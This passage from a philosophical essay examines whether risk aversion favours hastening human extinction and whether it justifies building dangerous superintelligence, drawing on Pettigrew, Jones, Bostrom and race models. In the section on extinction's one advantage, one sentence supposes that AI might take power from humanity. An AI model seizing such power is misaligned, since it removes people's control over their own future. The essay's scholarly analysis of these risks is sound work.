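Caution affects the answer less when the happy future is more likely. At Pettigrew's odds of 100 to 1, p^1.5 favours extinction only if the happy future is less likely than about 1 in 10,000. Someone who gives the happy future a 10% chance, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario of a near-best future, would have to think misery more than 3% likely for p^1.5 to favour extinction. People who are optimistic about humanity's potential can therefore be moderately cautious and still want to prevent extinction. The argument has more force for people who think both extremes are very unlikely.

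With p², the happy future in the top row contributes only about a hundredth as much to the score as the mediocre one, even though it is worth 100 million times as much. Someone with this attitude hardly cares about the happy future that longtermists hope for, and mainly compares mediocre survival with misery.

The shape of the risk function matters at least as much as these probabilities. A power such as p^1.5 shrinks small chances by a factor that grows without limit as they get smaller, and a person's choices about coin tosses are little evidence of whether their caution works like that. The function r(p) = 0.41p + 0.59p² is also convex and also makes an even chance of 100 worth about 35. But it gives a tiny chance of the best outcome a weight of about 41% of its probability, and a tiny chance of the worst a weight of about 159%. The odds of happiness over misery then fall from 100:1 to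 about 26:1, and the Happy Future Fund is easily the better choice.

Two people could therefore make nearly the same choices in everyday life and disagree completely about extinction. Experience does little to settle their disagreement, since nobody has had to weigh a one-in-100,000 chance of a billion happy years against a one-in-ten-million chance of a billion miserable ones. The S-shaped risk functions that Buchak attributes to many people would also give the happy future more weight than its probability. They would increase the weight of the miserable future too, but they would have to increase it about 100 times more to reverse the ranking.

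### From one person's caution to everyone's duty

So far the argument applies only to donors who are risk-averse themselves. A risk-neutral donor could accept it and still support the Happy Future Fund. Pettigrew argues that even a risk-neutral donor should give to the Quiet End Foundation, because the choice affects other people and most people are risk-averse.

Pettigrew starts with eight climbers roped together on a snowy mountain. The leader has to decide whether to attempt a dangerous section. If she falls, the whole group will fall and be seriously injured. The climbers agree about the chances and about how good or bad each outcome would be, but they differ in their attitudes to risk. Five would go on and three would turn back, and the leader has no time to consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, even though most of them would go on. If he is right, people who choose for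 others should give extra weight to the attitudes of the cautious.

Buchak had proposed a stronger rule for choices that affect one other person. Her Risk Principle requires choosers to use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise to assume "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) describes her supporting example, in which an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would leave moderate pain with a spasm and mild pain in a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks that someone who doesn't know the acquaintance's attitude to risk should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

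"Within reason" allows a great deal of caution. Buchak suggests that a person could reasonably care five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half, but not much more. To that person, an even chance of 100 or nothing would be worth only about 17. Among power functions, this corresponds to about p^2.6, considerably more cautious than anything in the table above. With a one-in-ten chance of the happy future, someone this cautious would favour extinction if the chance of misery were higher than about 1 in 400. Buchak uses her principle to argue for very cautious choices whenever the largest effects fall on future people, whose attitudes to risk nobody knows, and she applies it to climate policy.

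Pettigrew thinks Buchak's rule is too strict. Suppose there were overwhelming evidence that an acquaintance likes taking risks, and only a one-in-a-million chance that he is extremely cautious. The rule would still require someone choosing for him to assume that he is extremely cautious, because she doesn't know that he isn't. Pettigrew would have her use the evidence and then lean towards caution. He also wouldn't let the most cautious member of a group decide for everybody. A reasonable person could be cautious enough to reject nuclear power, but a government may still build nuclear power stations if the great majority think the benefits outweigh the dangers.

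Pettigrew also restricts the rule to choices that might cause harm. So a traveller who picks a holiday for herself and a cautious friend can choose a city that could be good or wonderful over one that is sure to be very good, because the friend would enjoy either. For choices that risk harm, he suggests averaging everyone's risk functions, with more weight on the cautious ones. Studies find that most people are risk-averse, and he expects this to remain true. The average might then be cautious enough to favour extinction, and every donor would have to use it, whatever her own attitude to risk.

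Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) argue in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that the climbs give little support to this principle. A more natural explanation is that the leader shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also fits cases that Pettigrew's principle handles badly. If a patient has agreed to a risky operation that is likely to help, the doctor may perform it even without knowing the patient's attitude to risk. And it seems fine to give somebody a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash. Pettigrew can allow the gift only by restricting his principle to harmful outcomes, whereas an explanation based on harm and consent allows it without that restriction. That explanation would also count against any attempt to end humanity without the consent of people alive today.

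Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also question why a donor should adopt other people's attitudes to risk at all, unless she is their elected representative or legal proxy. Buchak regards such an attitude as a person's own judgement about how to pursue her goals when she is uncertain. If it is only that, somebody who wants to serve her interests has little reason to follow it. If it does reflect her interests, there is a conflict with impartiality. They imagine a choice between two policies for Ann and Bob, who both have the Allais preferences:

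| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | Ann: small benefit; Bob: large benefit | Ann: small benefit; Bob: nothing | Ann: small benefit; Bob: nothing |
| Policy Y | Ann: large benefit; Bob: small benefit | Ann: nothing; Bob: small benefit | Ann: small benefit; Bob: nothing |

Ann prefers Policy X because it guarantees her the small benefit. Bob prefers it because he would rather have a 1% chance of the large benefit than a 2% chance of the small one. But in every column the two policies provide the same benefits and differ only in who gets them, so an impartial policymaker should find them equally good. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the most promising response is to deny that people's attitudes to risk reflect their interests, at least if preferences like Ann and Bob's are rational. If that is right, policymakers have one less reason to use those attitudes.

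If a donor's own risk aversion leads her to support the Quiet End Foundation, none of these objections gives her a reason not to. But they do make it much harder to argue that a risk-neutral donor must support it too.

### Choosing for people who may never exist

The climbers all exist whichever way the leader turns, but almost everyone with a stake in human extinction will exist only if it doesn't happen, and today's choices may also affect what those people are like. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh illustrate the problem with a prospective parent who can have a child in her turbulent twenties or wait until her thirties and have a different child. The first child would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up to be cautious. The second would be sure to have a satisfied life but would grow up to love risk. The cautious child's attitude to risk would favour waiting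 and the risk-loving child's would favour the earlier gamble, so either choice is wrong by the attitude of the child she has.

One response is to judge each option by the attitudes of the people who would exist under that option. This leads to other strange results. Suppose a parent can raise a child in a suburb or in a city. In either place, the child has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, but the suburb is slightly more pleasant. The child would grow up risk-averse in the suburb and risk-loving in the city. A risk-loving person values the gamble more, so on this view the parent ought to choose the city, even though life there would be slightly worse whether it turned out happy or unhappy.

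Pettigrew foresees some of this difficulty and claims only that if caution would be right for each possible population considered alone, it is also right when nobody knows which population will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population would be cautious, and point out that the puzzles return if some are merely more cautious than others. The evidence that most people are risk-averse comes from studies of people in recent decades, but the model covers a billion years.

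Mogensen raises a deeper problem about what respecting people's attitudes involves. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Total welfare would certainly rise from 10 to 11. If the chooser adds up welfare and then applies a risk function to the total, as Pettigrew does, she tosses the coin however cautious the two people are. But if both have the risk function p², each values the toss at only 2.75 and would refuse it. Mogensen argues that a principle based on respect for their attitudes can't require the chooser to override them both. She should work out how good the gamble is for each person by that person's own standards and then combine the results.

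This order of calculation doesn't fit the ethics Pettigrew set out to test. In Ann and Bob's case, it favours Policy X even though the outcomes of X and Y are equally good in every column. A consequentialist, who thinks only the goodness of outcomes matters, has no reason to prefer X.

Pettigrew replied in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that the chooser has to justify her attitude to risk to the people affected, rather than, or more than, the choice itself. Utilitarianism determines which outcomes are better but not how cautiously to pursue them. He compared this to a case where two people with the same evidence reasonably disagree about whether the stock market will rise. Somebody acting for both of them has to settle on a probability, and utilitarianism doesn't provide a way to do so. The chooser can likewise settle on an attitude to risk that she can justify to everyone, and then use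 it to pursue the greatest total welfare. If they complain that they all preferred another option, she can reply that each was thinking of their own welfare and she was thinking of the total.

In the journal version of *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) answers that a consequentialist still has no reason to favour the attitudes of the people affected. If many attitudes are equally good ways of pursuing the best outcomes, and only outcomes matter, a consequentialist may use any of them. A duty to pick one in particular has to come from respect for other people. Anyone who takes that respect seriously will find it hard to tell two people that she ignored what they both wanted but used the risk function they share. Mogensen seems right, and the consequentialist reply protects Pettigrew's formula but gives up much of the reason for caring about other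 people's attitudes.

Calculating person by person, as Mogensen recommends, doesn't rescue the argument for extinction either. A person who might never exist has no welfare level in the outcomes where she doesn't exist, so we can't calculate how good the whole gamble is for her. Some philosophers would give her a welfare of zero in those outcomes, but Mogensen finds it incredible that nonexistent people have any welfare level. Counting only people who are certain to exist avoids the difficulty but leaves out nearly everyone in the long-run future.

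Mogensen also considers a rule that works out each person's prospects assuming that her population exists, then applies the risk function again across the possible populations. In one example with three equally likely cases, adding a person with a life worth living in one case lowers the gamble's score from 6.67 to 4.56, although nobody is worse off. This happens because the same people now exist in two of the cases, so the rule groups those cases together and applies the risk function to them twice. Mogensen knows of no principle that respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when it isn't.

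### Reducing the risk of misery directly

A donor who relies on her own attitude to risk avoids these difficulties. Even so, the four futures need not give her a reason to support the Quiet End Foundation, because she isn't limited to Pettigrew's two charities. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working against things that could make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. For a given reduction in the chance of misery, moving the probability to mediocre or happy futures is better than moving it to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk.

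In Pettigrew's model, the direct approach needs only a tiny shift in probability to match the Quiet End Foundation. The Foundation raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 but lowers the chance of misery by only about 1 in a trillion, and it also makes good futures less likely. With the risk function r(p) = p^1.5, a charity would do as much good as the Foundation by moving a probability of about 0.6 in a trillion from the miserable future to the mediocre one.

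Pettigrew does consider spending money on the quality of the future, but he lets both charities do it. With p^1.5, the Happy Future Fund soon takes the lead. With p^1.7, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead until the happy future is about twice as likely as before and the miserable one about a fifth as likely. With p², even a ninefold cut in the chance of misery isn't enough to put the Happy Future Fund ahead. This is a fair comparison of two charities that both also work to improve the future, but it doesn't show that a cautious donor should fund extinction when she could spend all her money on improving the future.

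Extinction's one advantage is that it would rule out human misery for good, whereas a surviving civilisation could become miserable later. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that real attempts to hasten extinction could make misery more likely. Voluntary extinction is implausible, because it would require everyone to stop having children. Other routes, such as a great war or a reckless rush to advanced AI, could leave survivors in a much worse world, and AI might take power from humanity without killing everyone. Even a tiny added risk of misery would be decisive in Pettigrew's model. With p^1.5, the Quiet End Foundation's advantage disappears if it adds one chance of long misery for every 17 million chances of extinction.

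A common argument for delaying extinction is that humanity could use the time to learn whether its future is worth having and to prevent disasters elsewhere in the universe. REU can undermine this argument, as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show with an example of two planets. Wherever civilisation exists, it has a 70% chance of becoming a utopia worth 100 and a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia worth −100. With r(p) = p², this gamble scores −2 for a single planet, so a cautious person would rather have no civilisation there. Humanity can die out now and leave the other planet alone, which scores −2. Or it can wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of working and would let it prevent civilisation on the other planet before dying out itself. Waiting scores −15.5, which is worse than dying out now.

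That is a strange result, since waiting offers a chance to cancel a gamble that the same person thinks is worse than nothing. It happens because halving the chance of utopia cuts its weight from 0.49 to about 0.12, while halving the chance of dystopia cuts its weight only from 0.51 to about 0.28. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is reason enough to abandon REU. But the result weakens Pettigrew's argument, because the same steep discount on unlikely good outcomes makes extinction look attractive in his model.

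Someone who accepts REU anyway should consider what kind of survival a programme promotes. With Pettigrew's numbers and r(p) = p^1.5, increasing the chance of survival by 1% is worthwhile if it also cuts the chance of misery given survival by about 0.6%. Work on AI would fail this test if it made extinction less likely but did nothing about permanent tyranny or mass suffering, but it could pass if it made all three less likely.

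## Can risk aversion support building dangerous AI?

Even a cautious person might have reason to build AI that could kill everyone, because the same AI might cure most diseases and even ageing, and everyone who goes without those cures will die anyway. Economists and philosophers have worked out how much risk of extinction such benefits could justify, and their answers differ widely. In one model, moderately risk-averse people should refuse nearly every gamble on AI unless it would also lengthen their lives. In another, they should accept a chance of extinction above 90% if the only alternative is never to build it.

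### Economic growth at the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of human extinction for every year it runs. Society can switch it off at any time and keep the income gained so far. To work out when society should do so, Jones applies a constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility curve to each person's consumption. The larger the curve's parameter γ, the faster extra consumption loses value. At γ = 1 the curve is a logarithm.

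Another year of AI adds 10% to everyone's consumption and gives everyone a 1% chance of losing their future. This is a good trade as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. This multiple rises as people get richer, because extra consumption benefits them less while being alive to enjoy it matters as much as ever, and society should switch the AI off when the multiple reaches ten.

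| γ | Years of AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With a logarithmic curve, the multiple rises by one each time consumption grows 2.7-fold, so getting from six to ten takes a 55-fold increase. With γ = 2, the multiple rises almost in proportion to consumption, so a 57% increase is enough. The result also depends heavily on how dangerous the AI is. If the yearly risk were 2%, society should stop at a multiple of five, which Americans have already passed, so none of these curves would justify running the AI. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

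The number of people who will live in the future does not affect this result. Each of them would gain from the extra income and lose everything if humanity died out, so a larger future population increases both sides of the comparison equally. But this assumes that consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever. Houlden (2024) extends Jones's paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, to allow for growth from other sources and a pause to work on safety, and finds a weaker case for accepting high levels of risk.

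### Why longer lives justify more risk

In Jones's second model, adopting AI is a single gamble in which either everyone dies at once or the benefits arrive and the danger is over. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting for different benefits.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
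|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

For someone with γ = 2, even infinite consumption isn't worth a 10% risk of death. On Jones's scale, death scores 0, a year of life at today's consumption scores 6, and no amount of consumption can raise that score above 7. Infinite consumption therefore makes each year of life only a sixth better. If people would otherwise stay as rich as they are now, that gain would justify a risk of one in seven, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would provide half of the gain anyway, once later years are discounted, so the acceptable risk is 7.1%.

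The benefit of longer life isn't capped in this way. An extra year alive adds 6 or 7 points, however rich people already are. Jones says lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk, since both change people's chances of being alive. Halving mortality raises the discounted value of a steady stream of good years by a third. That alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction, and it accounts for most of the 29% in the table.

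Caring more about the distant future can lower or raise the risk a planner accepts. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2. But if AI also halves mortality, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The birth rate stays constant in this version, so lower mortality makes the population grow permanently faster, and a patient planner values all of those extra lives. In another of Jones's examples, the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespans. A utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would then accept a risk of up to 50%.

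These last results are less surprising given that society must take the gamble now or never get the longer lives. If medicine could extend lives as much a century later without AI, a patient planner would lose little by waiting and would avoid the risk of losing everything.

### Forty years or 1,400

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people who are alive today. On average they have about 40 years left. Superintelligence, or AI far beyond human abilities, might cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07%. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now raises life expectancy when

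(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%.

Bostrom objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy player could put down the gun. He compares it instead to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, so not building superintelligence is also dangerous for the people he counts.

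A risk-averse person might still refuse these odds. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. So he also applies a CRRA curve, but to quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which give more weight to healthier or happier years. He uses γ = 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics.

A simple illustration shows how much the curve matters. Suppose that the utility of living for L more years is proportional to L^(1−γ), and that immediate death has a utility of zero. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the break-even risk is

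1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ)

The first row of the table uses this formula. The second discounts later years by 3% a year, one of the rates Bostrom considers, and the third shows the result if people gain only 20 years.

| Remaining life if the launch succeeds | Risk-neutral | γ = 0.26 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 93% | 83% | 30% |
| 1,400 years, with 3% discounting | 44% | 35% | 25% | 6% |
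| 60 years | 33% | 26% | 18% | 4% |

At γ = 0.26, risk aversion hardly changes the result, and even at γ = 0.5 the break-even risk is still 83%. A 3% discount rate lowers the acceptable risk far more than either level of risk aversion, because it makes the later centuries of a very long life almost worthless. The 97% figure therefore depends more on how much people value being alive centuries from now than on their tolerance for risk.

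### How long to wait

Superintelligence could be launched after a delay, rather than today or never. Waiting allows more work on safety, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, and safety work reduces the remaining risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. The best plan is to wait until another year of safety work would save fewer people than would die during the delay.

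Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. In the first year, waiting removes 5 percentage points of risk, so it is clearly worthwhile. After a little over nine years, the risk is about 19%, and another year would remove less than 2 points. About 2.5% of people would die during that year, and most of them would have survived a launch. So they should launch at that point, with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

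Bostrom then adds 3% discounting, the assumption that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and finally the CRRA curve. His formulas give these results when risk falls by a tenth each year:

| Version of the model | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | Best delay if risk starts at 50% | Risk at launch after starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
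| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
| With discounting and life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 25% |
| The same with γ = 0.26 | About 1 year | 8.4 years | 21% |

Risk aversion adds a year or two to the delay and lowers the final risk by about 4 points. Bostrom reaches the same conclusion across a much wider range of cases. He also tries a curve in which relative risk aversion increases with the size of the prize. He usually gets similar dates, but with this curve the best delay can be much longer when the future is very good and discounting is low.

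In the model, the longest delays come from a high initial risk combined with safety progress that is neither very fast nor very slow. In the simplest version, with a 50% starting risk, people should wait about four years if the risk halves every year, because most of it is soon gone. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, they should launch immediately, because waiting reduces it too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime.

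Bostrom doubts that safety progress will be steady. Until someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across all areas, researchers have to work with weaker systems. Once AGI exists, they can test it directly and use it in their work. He expects rapid progress for the first few weeks or months, then slower progress as they run out of easy problems. His advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it widely, often for a few months to a few years.

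The pause would also give people time to respond to test results. In a version of the model with periodic safety tests, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This works better than any fixed launch date, but it only helps if the people in charge are willing to delay when the results are bad.

### Three different curves

Jones's γ of 2 and Bostrom's 0.26 apply to different things, so the higher number doesn't mean that Jones assumes much more cautious people. In Jones's models, the curve applies to what people consume in a year, and an extra year of life counts in full, apart from discounting, however many years a person has already had. Bostrom's curve applies to the total amount of good life a person gets, so an extra year adds less value the more good life the person has already had.

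In Bostrom's version, any γ of 1 or more would make immediate death infinitely bad, so even a tiny risk of it would rule out launching at once. Jones avoids this by adding a constant to utility, so that death scores 0 and an ordinary year scores 6. With γ = 2, his planner can still accept a 4% risk of extinction.

Evidence about how steep either curve should be comes from choices with much lower stakes. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, try consumption curves with γ between 0.7 and 2 and prefer values above 1, which fit most estimates of individuals' preferences. But they warn that the curve also describes how willing people are to move consumption from one time to another. It isn't obvious that the same number should determine how willing humanity is to risk extinction.

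Estimates for life years have a similar weakness, since nobody has had to choose between 40 years and 1,400. One way to judge them is to apply them to a more familiar length of life. Someone with γ = 0.26 would accept up to a 40% chance of dying today to double their remaining years from 40 to 80. At γ = 0.9, they would accept at most 7%. A person who finds 40% absurd but 7% just about tolerable has a break-even risk of around 30% in Bostrom's undiscounted choice, or 6% with discounting. Both are still high risks of extinction, but far below 97%.

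There may also be a limit to how much life people want. Bostrom considers the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more. This would favour a longer delay, mainly because young people would have more to lose from an early launch and less to gain. He rejects the view, partly because old age now usually comes with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but much weaker evidence about how much people would value another century after living for 800 years.

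A third option is to apply the curve to the value of humanity's whole future, as in the comparison of Plans A and B. This changes which option looks safe. Without superintelligence, nearly everyone alive today will be dead within a century, but humanity is in much less danger because new generations replace the old ones. A 50-year delay would deprive most living people of the chance of a much longer life, but it would take up very little of a future that could last millions of years. Bostrom himself notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be best from this impersonal point of view if they lowered existential risk.

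The difference is large even without any risk aversion. Suppose again that AI risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, but that waiting carries a 0.1% yearly chance that something else destroys humanity, instead of a 2.5% yearly death rate. If the aim is to maximise humanity's chance of surviving, the best delay is about 38 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch is just under 1% instead of 19%. The 0.1% is only an illustration, and Bostrom expects dangers from other technologies to grow. But the two points of view would lead to similar launch dates only if the background risk of extinction were as high as the present death rate of individuals.

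So risk aversion can favour either building AI or waiting. It favours waiting if the status quo is a fairly safe future for humanity. For people who are sure to die without AI, it reduces the value of a very long life, but they also have little to lose.

### What the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to ignoring everyone who isn't alive yet. Many people who exist now care about what happens after their deaths, so even an analysis of their own preferences should include the future of humanity. Bostrom discusses concern only for other living people, and thinks that the old caring about their grandchildren and the young caring about their grandparents may roughly cancel out. Nothing similar offsets concern for people who don't exist yet.

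Even a little concern for future generations could make a big difference. In the simplest timing model, with a 50% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, life expectancy is highest if people launch after about nine years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for future generations' sake, they could wait nearly 20 years, which would cut the risk of extinction from about 19% to about 6%.

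Häggström worries that readers will treat a result about one narrow set of interests as advice about what to do. Bostrom says in the paper that he is leaving the impersonal perspective for later work and that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. He has since told critics that he wouldn't endorse the view that only existing people matter, all things considered, but thinks it could be part of a more complex and plausible one. That is a fair reason to study the view, but it also means that the dates in his tables are based on only one part of morality.

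Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anybody builds superintelligence, though requiring everyone's agreement would be too much. He also suspects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find even 1% absurd. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's explanation of the roped climbers supports Häggström, because it also depends on consent. So does Bostrom's own comparison with surgery, since a surgeon needs the patient's agreement.

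People would find it hard to agree on a launch date because their interests conflict. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and are less able to wait, so an earlier launch is generally better for them than for people who are young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually make the best launch date earlier. Jones similarly finds that because poor people gain more from extra consumption, they have more reason to gamble on growth than rich people with the same attitude to risk.

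This argument assumes that the worst off would share in the benefits. Bostrom's calculations use an average for the whole world, and he sets aside whether citizens of the leading country or the people who build the technology would gain more than others. If only rich people got the new medicine, the poor would bear the same risk of extinction without the benefit meant to justify it.

Both models also treat extinction as just a large number of individual deaths. Jones admits that his planner is indifferent between 10% of people dying for certain and a 10% chance that everyone dies. Either way, each person faces a 10% chance of death. Many people think extinction is worse, and he grants that this could justify accepting less risk. Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary explanation for this intuition. A population can recover from scattered deaths by having more children but can't recover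 from losing everyone at once, so evolution should favour more aversion to shared risks. This may explain the intuition, but the better justification for it is that if only some people die, the survivors could continue what the dead had valued.

Bostrom notes in a footnote that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. His simplest model therefore gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a plan that would certainly kill 97% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would find that plan acceptable, and anyone who cares about future generations has a reason to think the 97% chance of extinction is even worse, since it would probably leave nobody to have descendants.

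Bostrom has replied that the 97% figure was meant only to show when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that calling the risk acceptable would be misleading. He adds that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that people who value equality may object to such unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance beforehand. These replies seem right, but they mean that little follows from an increase in life expectancy. A gamble can raise everyone's life expectancy and still be wrong because of who imposes it, who dies, or what would be lost if it failed.

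### Paying to reduce the risk

People who disagree about whether to gamble on AI may still agree to reduce the risk. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI is coming. US government agencies value preventing a death at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States.

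His main example has a 1% risk of extinction over a decade, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. With γ = 2 for consumption and no value placed on future generations, society should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If people valued a future generation the size of the present one, it should spend 29.5%.

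The greatest uncertainty is whether spending would reduce the risk. Jones runs 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP and is at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. It is zero in a third, mostly because the risk is tiny or spending hardly reduces it. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost–benefit analysis supports much more government spending against catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future.

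The case for safety spending is more secure than the case for any of the launch dates. Such spending protects existing people from dying in a catastrophe and future generations from never existing, and it needn't delay the cures that Bostrom hopes for. The case also doesn't depend on whether the status quo is safe or deadly.

### Who takes the gamble

In all the models so far, a single planner weighs everyone's gains and losses. Growiec and Prettner expect the real decision to fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. These leaders could also feel that competition leaves them no choice. Humanity could then act as if it were far less cautious than most people are.

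More caution among these leaders might not be enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals racing to deploy AGI, where the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster would ruin both. A rival that waits is still exposed to disaster if the other deploys. The harm from a disaster is therefore the same whether a rival deploys or waits, so only the advantage of being first affects its choice. Both may deploy even though the expected outcome is negative, and the worse the potential disaster, the wider the range of conditions in which this can happen. This finding depends on the race already being under way. Tan contrasts it with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who find that two players choosing before a race begins can have a stable agreement to hold back if the harm from a disaster is greater than the advantage of going first.

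*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a race might speed up AI development. Each company gets the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger it adds. In an illustrative scenario, three competing companies go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, set to serve the companies' joint interests, would stretch this to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%. These figures depend on assumed inputs. In the model, the companies would choose the slower pace out of self-interest if they could bind one another to it.

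If only one company slows, the others respond only partly and most of the benefit disappears. Gan also doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, will slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. These points are a problem for Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI and then pause. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use up its lead on extra safety work. But he estimates current leads at a few months, and some of the pauses he recommends last for years.

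## Should suffering count for more than happiness, and what follows for AI?

In Pettigrew's model, the long miserable future is exactly as bad as the long happy one is good, and only risk aversion makes the misery decisive. Many people would reject this symmetry whatever their attitude to risk, because they think a year of agony is worse than a year of bliss is good. On their view, a future with equal amounts of each would be bad.

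Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. They concern the value of outcomes, so they matter even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose a planner can choose between two futures and is sure to get the one she picks. The first contains 12 units of good and 2 of bad, and the second contains 7 of good and none of bad. If goods and bads count equally, the first is better by 10 to 7. If bads count four times as much, the second is better by 7 to 4. Risk aversion can't affect this choice because neither option is a gamble.

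### Exchange rates, thresholds and neutrality

The mildest suffering-focused views set an exchange rate, so that a unit of suffering counts for, say, four times as much as a unit of happiness. Lukas Gloor, a researcher on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), points out that happiness and suffering have no natural units, so an exchange rate means little unless we specify which experiences it compares. A rate for headaches and good meals may not hold for the worst torture and the greatest bliss.

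Someone might want a high rate because they think pain is often more intense than pleasure, or because they think pain matters more even at equal intensity. Reducing Suffering, a website on the ethics of suffering, accepts both claims. It says that severe pains in evolved animals are generally more intense than severe pleasures, though the underlying processes seem fairly symmetric in principle. It also argues that even if other minds could feel pleasures as strong as the strongest pains, preventing the pains would still be especially urgent.

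The reason for giving suffering more weight than happiness matters for a future full of digital minds. Gloor mentions an evolutionary explanation for why pain can be more intense than pleasure. Animals that could make themselves blissful at will would neglect everything else, so evolution may have limited pleasure more strictly than pain. Engineers could remove that limit in artificial minds. The exchange rate might then fall towards 1 if intensity is the only reason it is high, but better engineering wouldn't remove any special urgency that suffering has.

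Threshold views make the stronger claim that some suffering is so terrible that no amount of happiness for others can make up for it. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, argues for a principle of sympathy for intense suffering and against creating happiness if doing so causes suffering. The philosopher Karl Popper is an older source for this way of thinking. He wrote, as quoted in *Compassionate Principlism*, that human suffering makes "a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help", and that there is no similar call to make a contented person happier.

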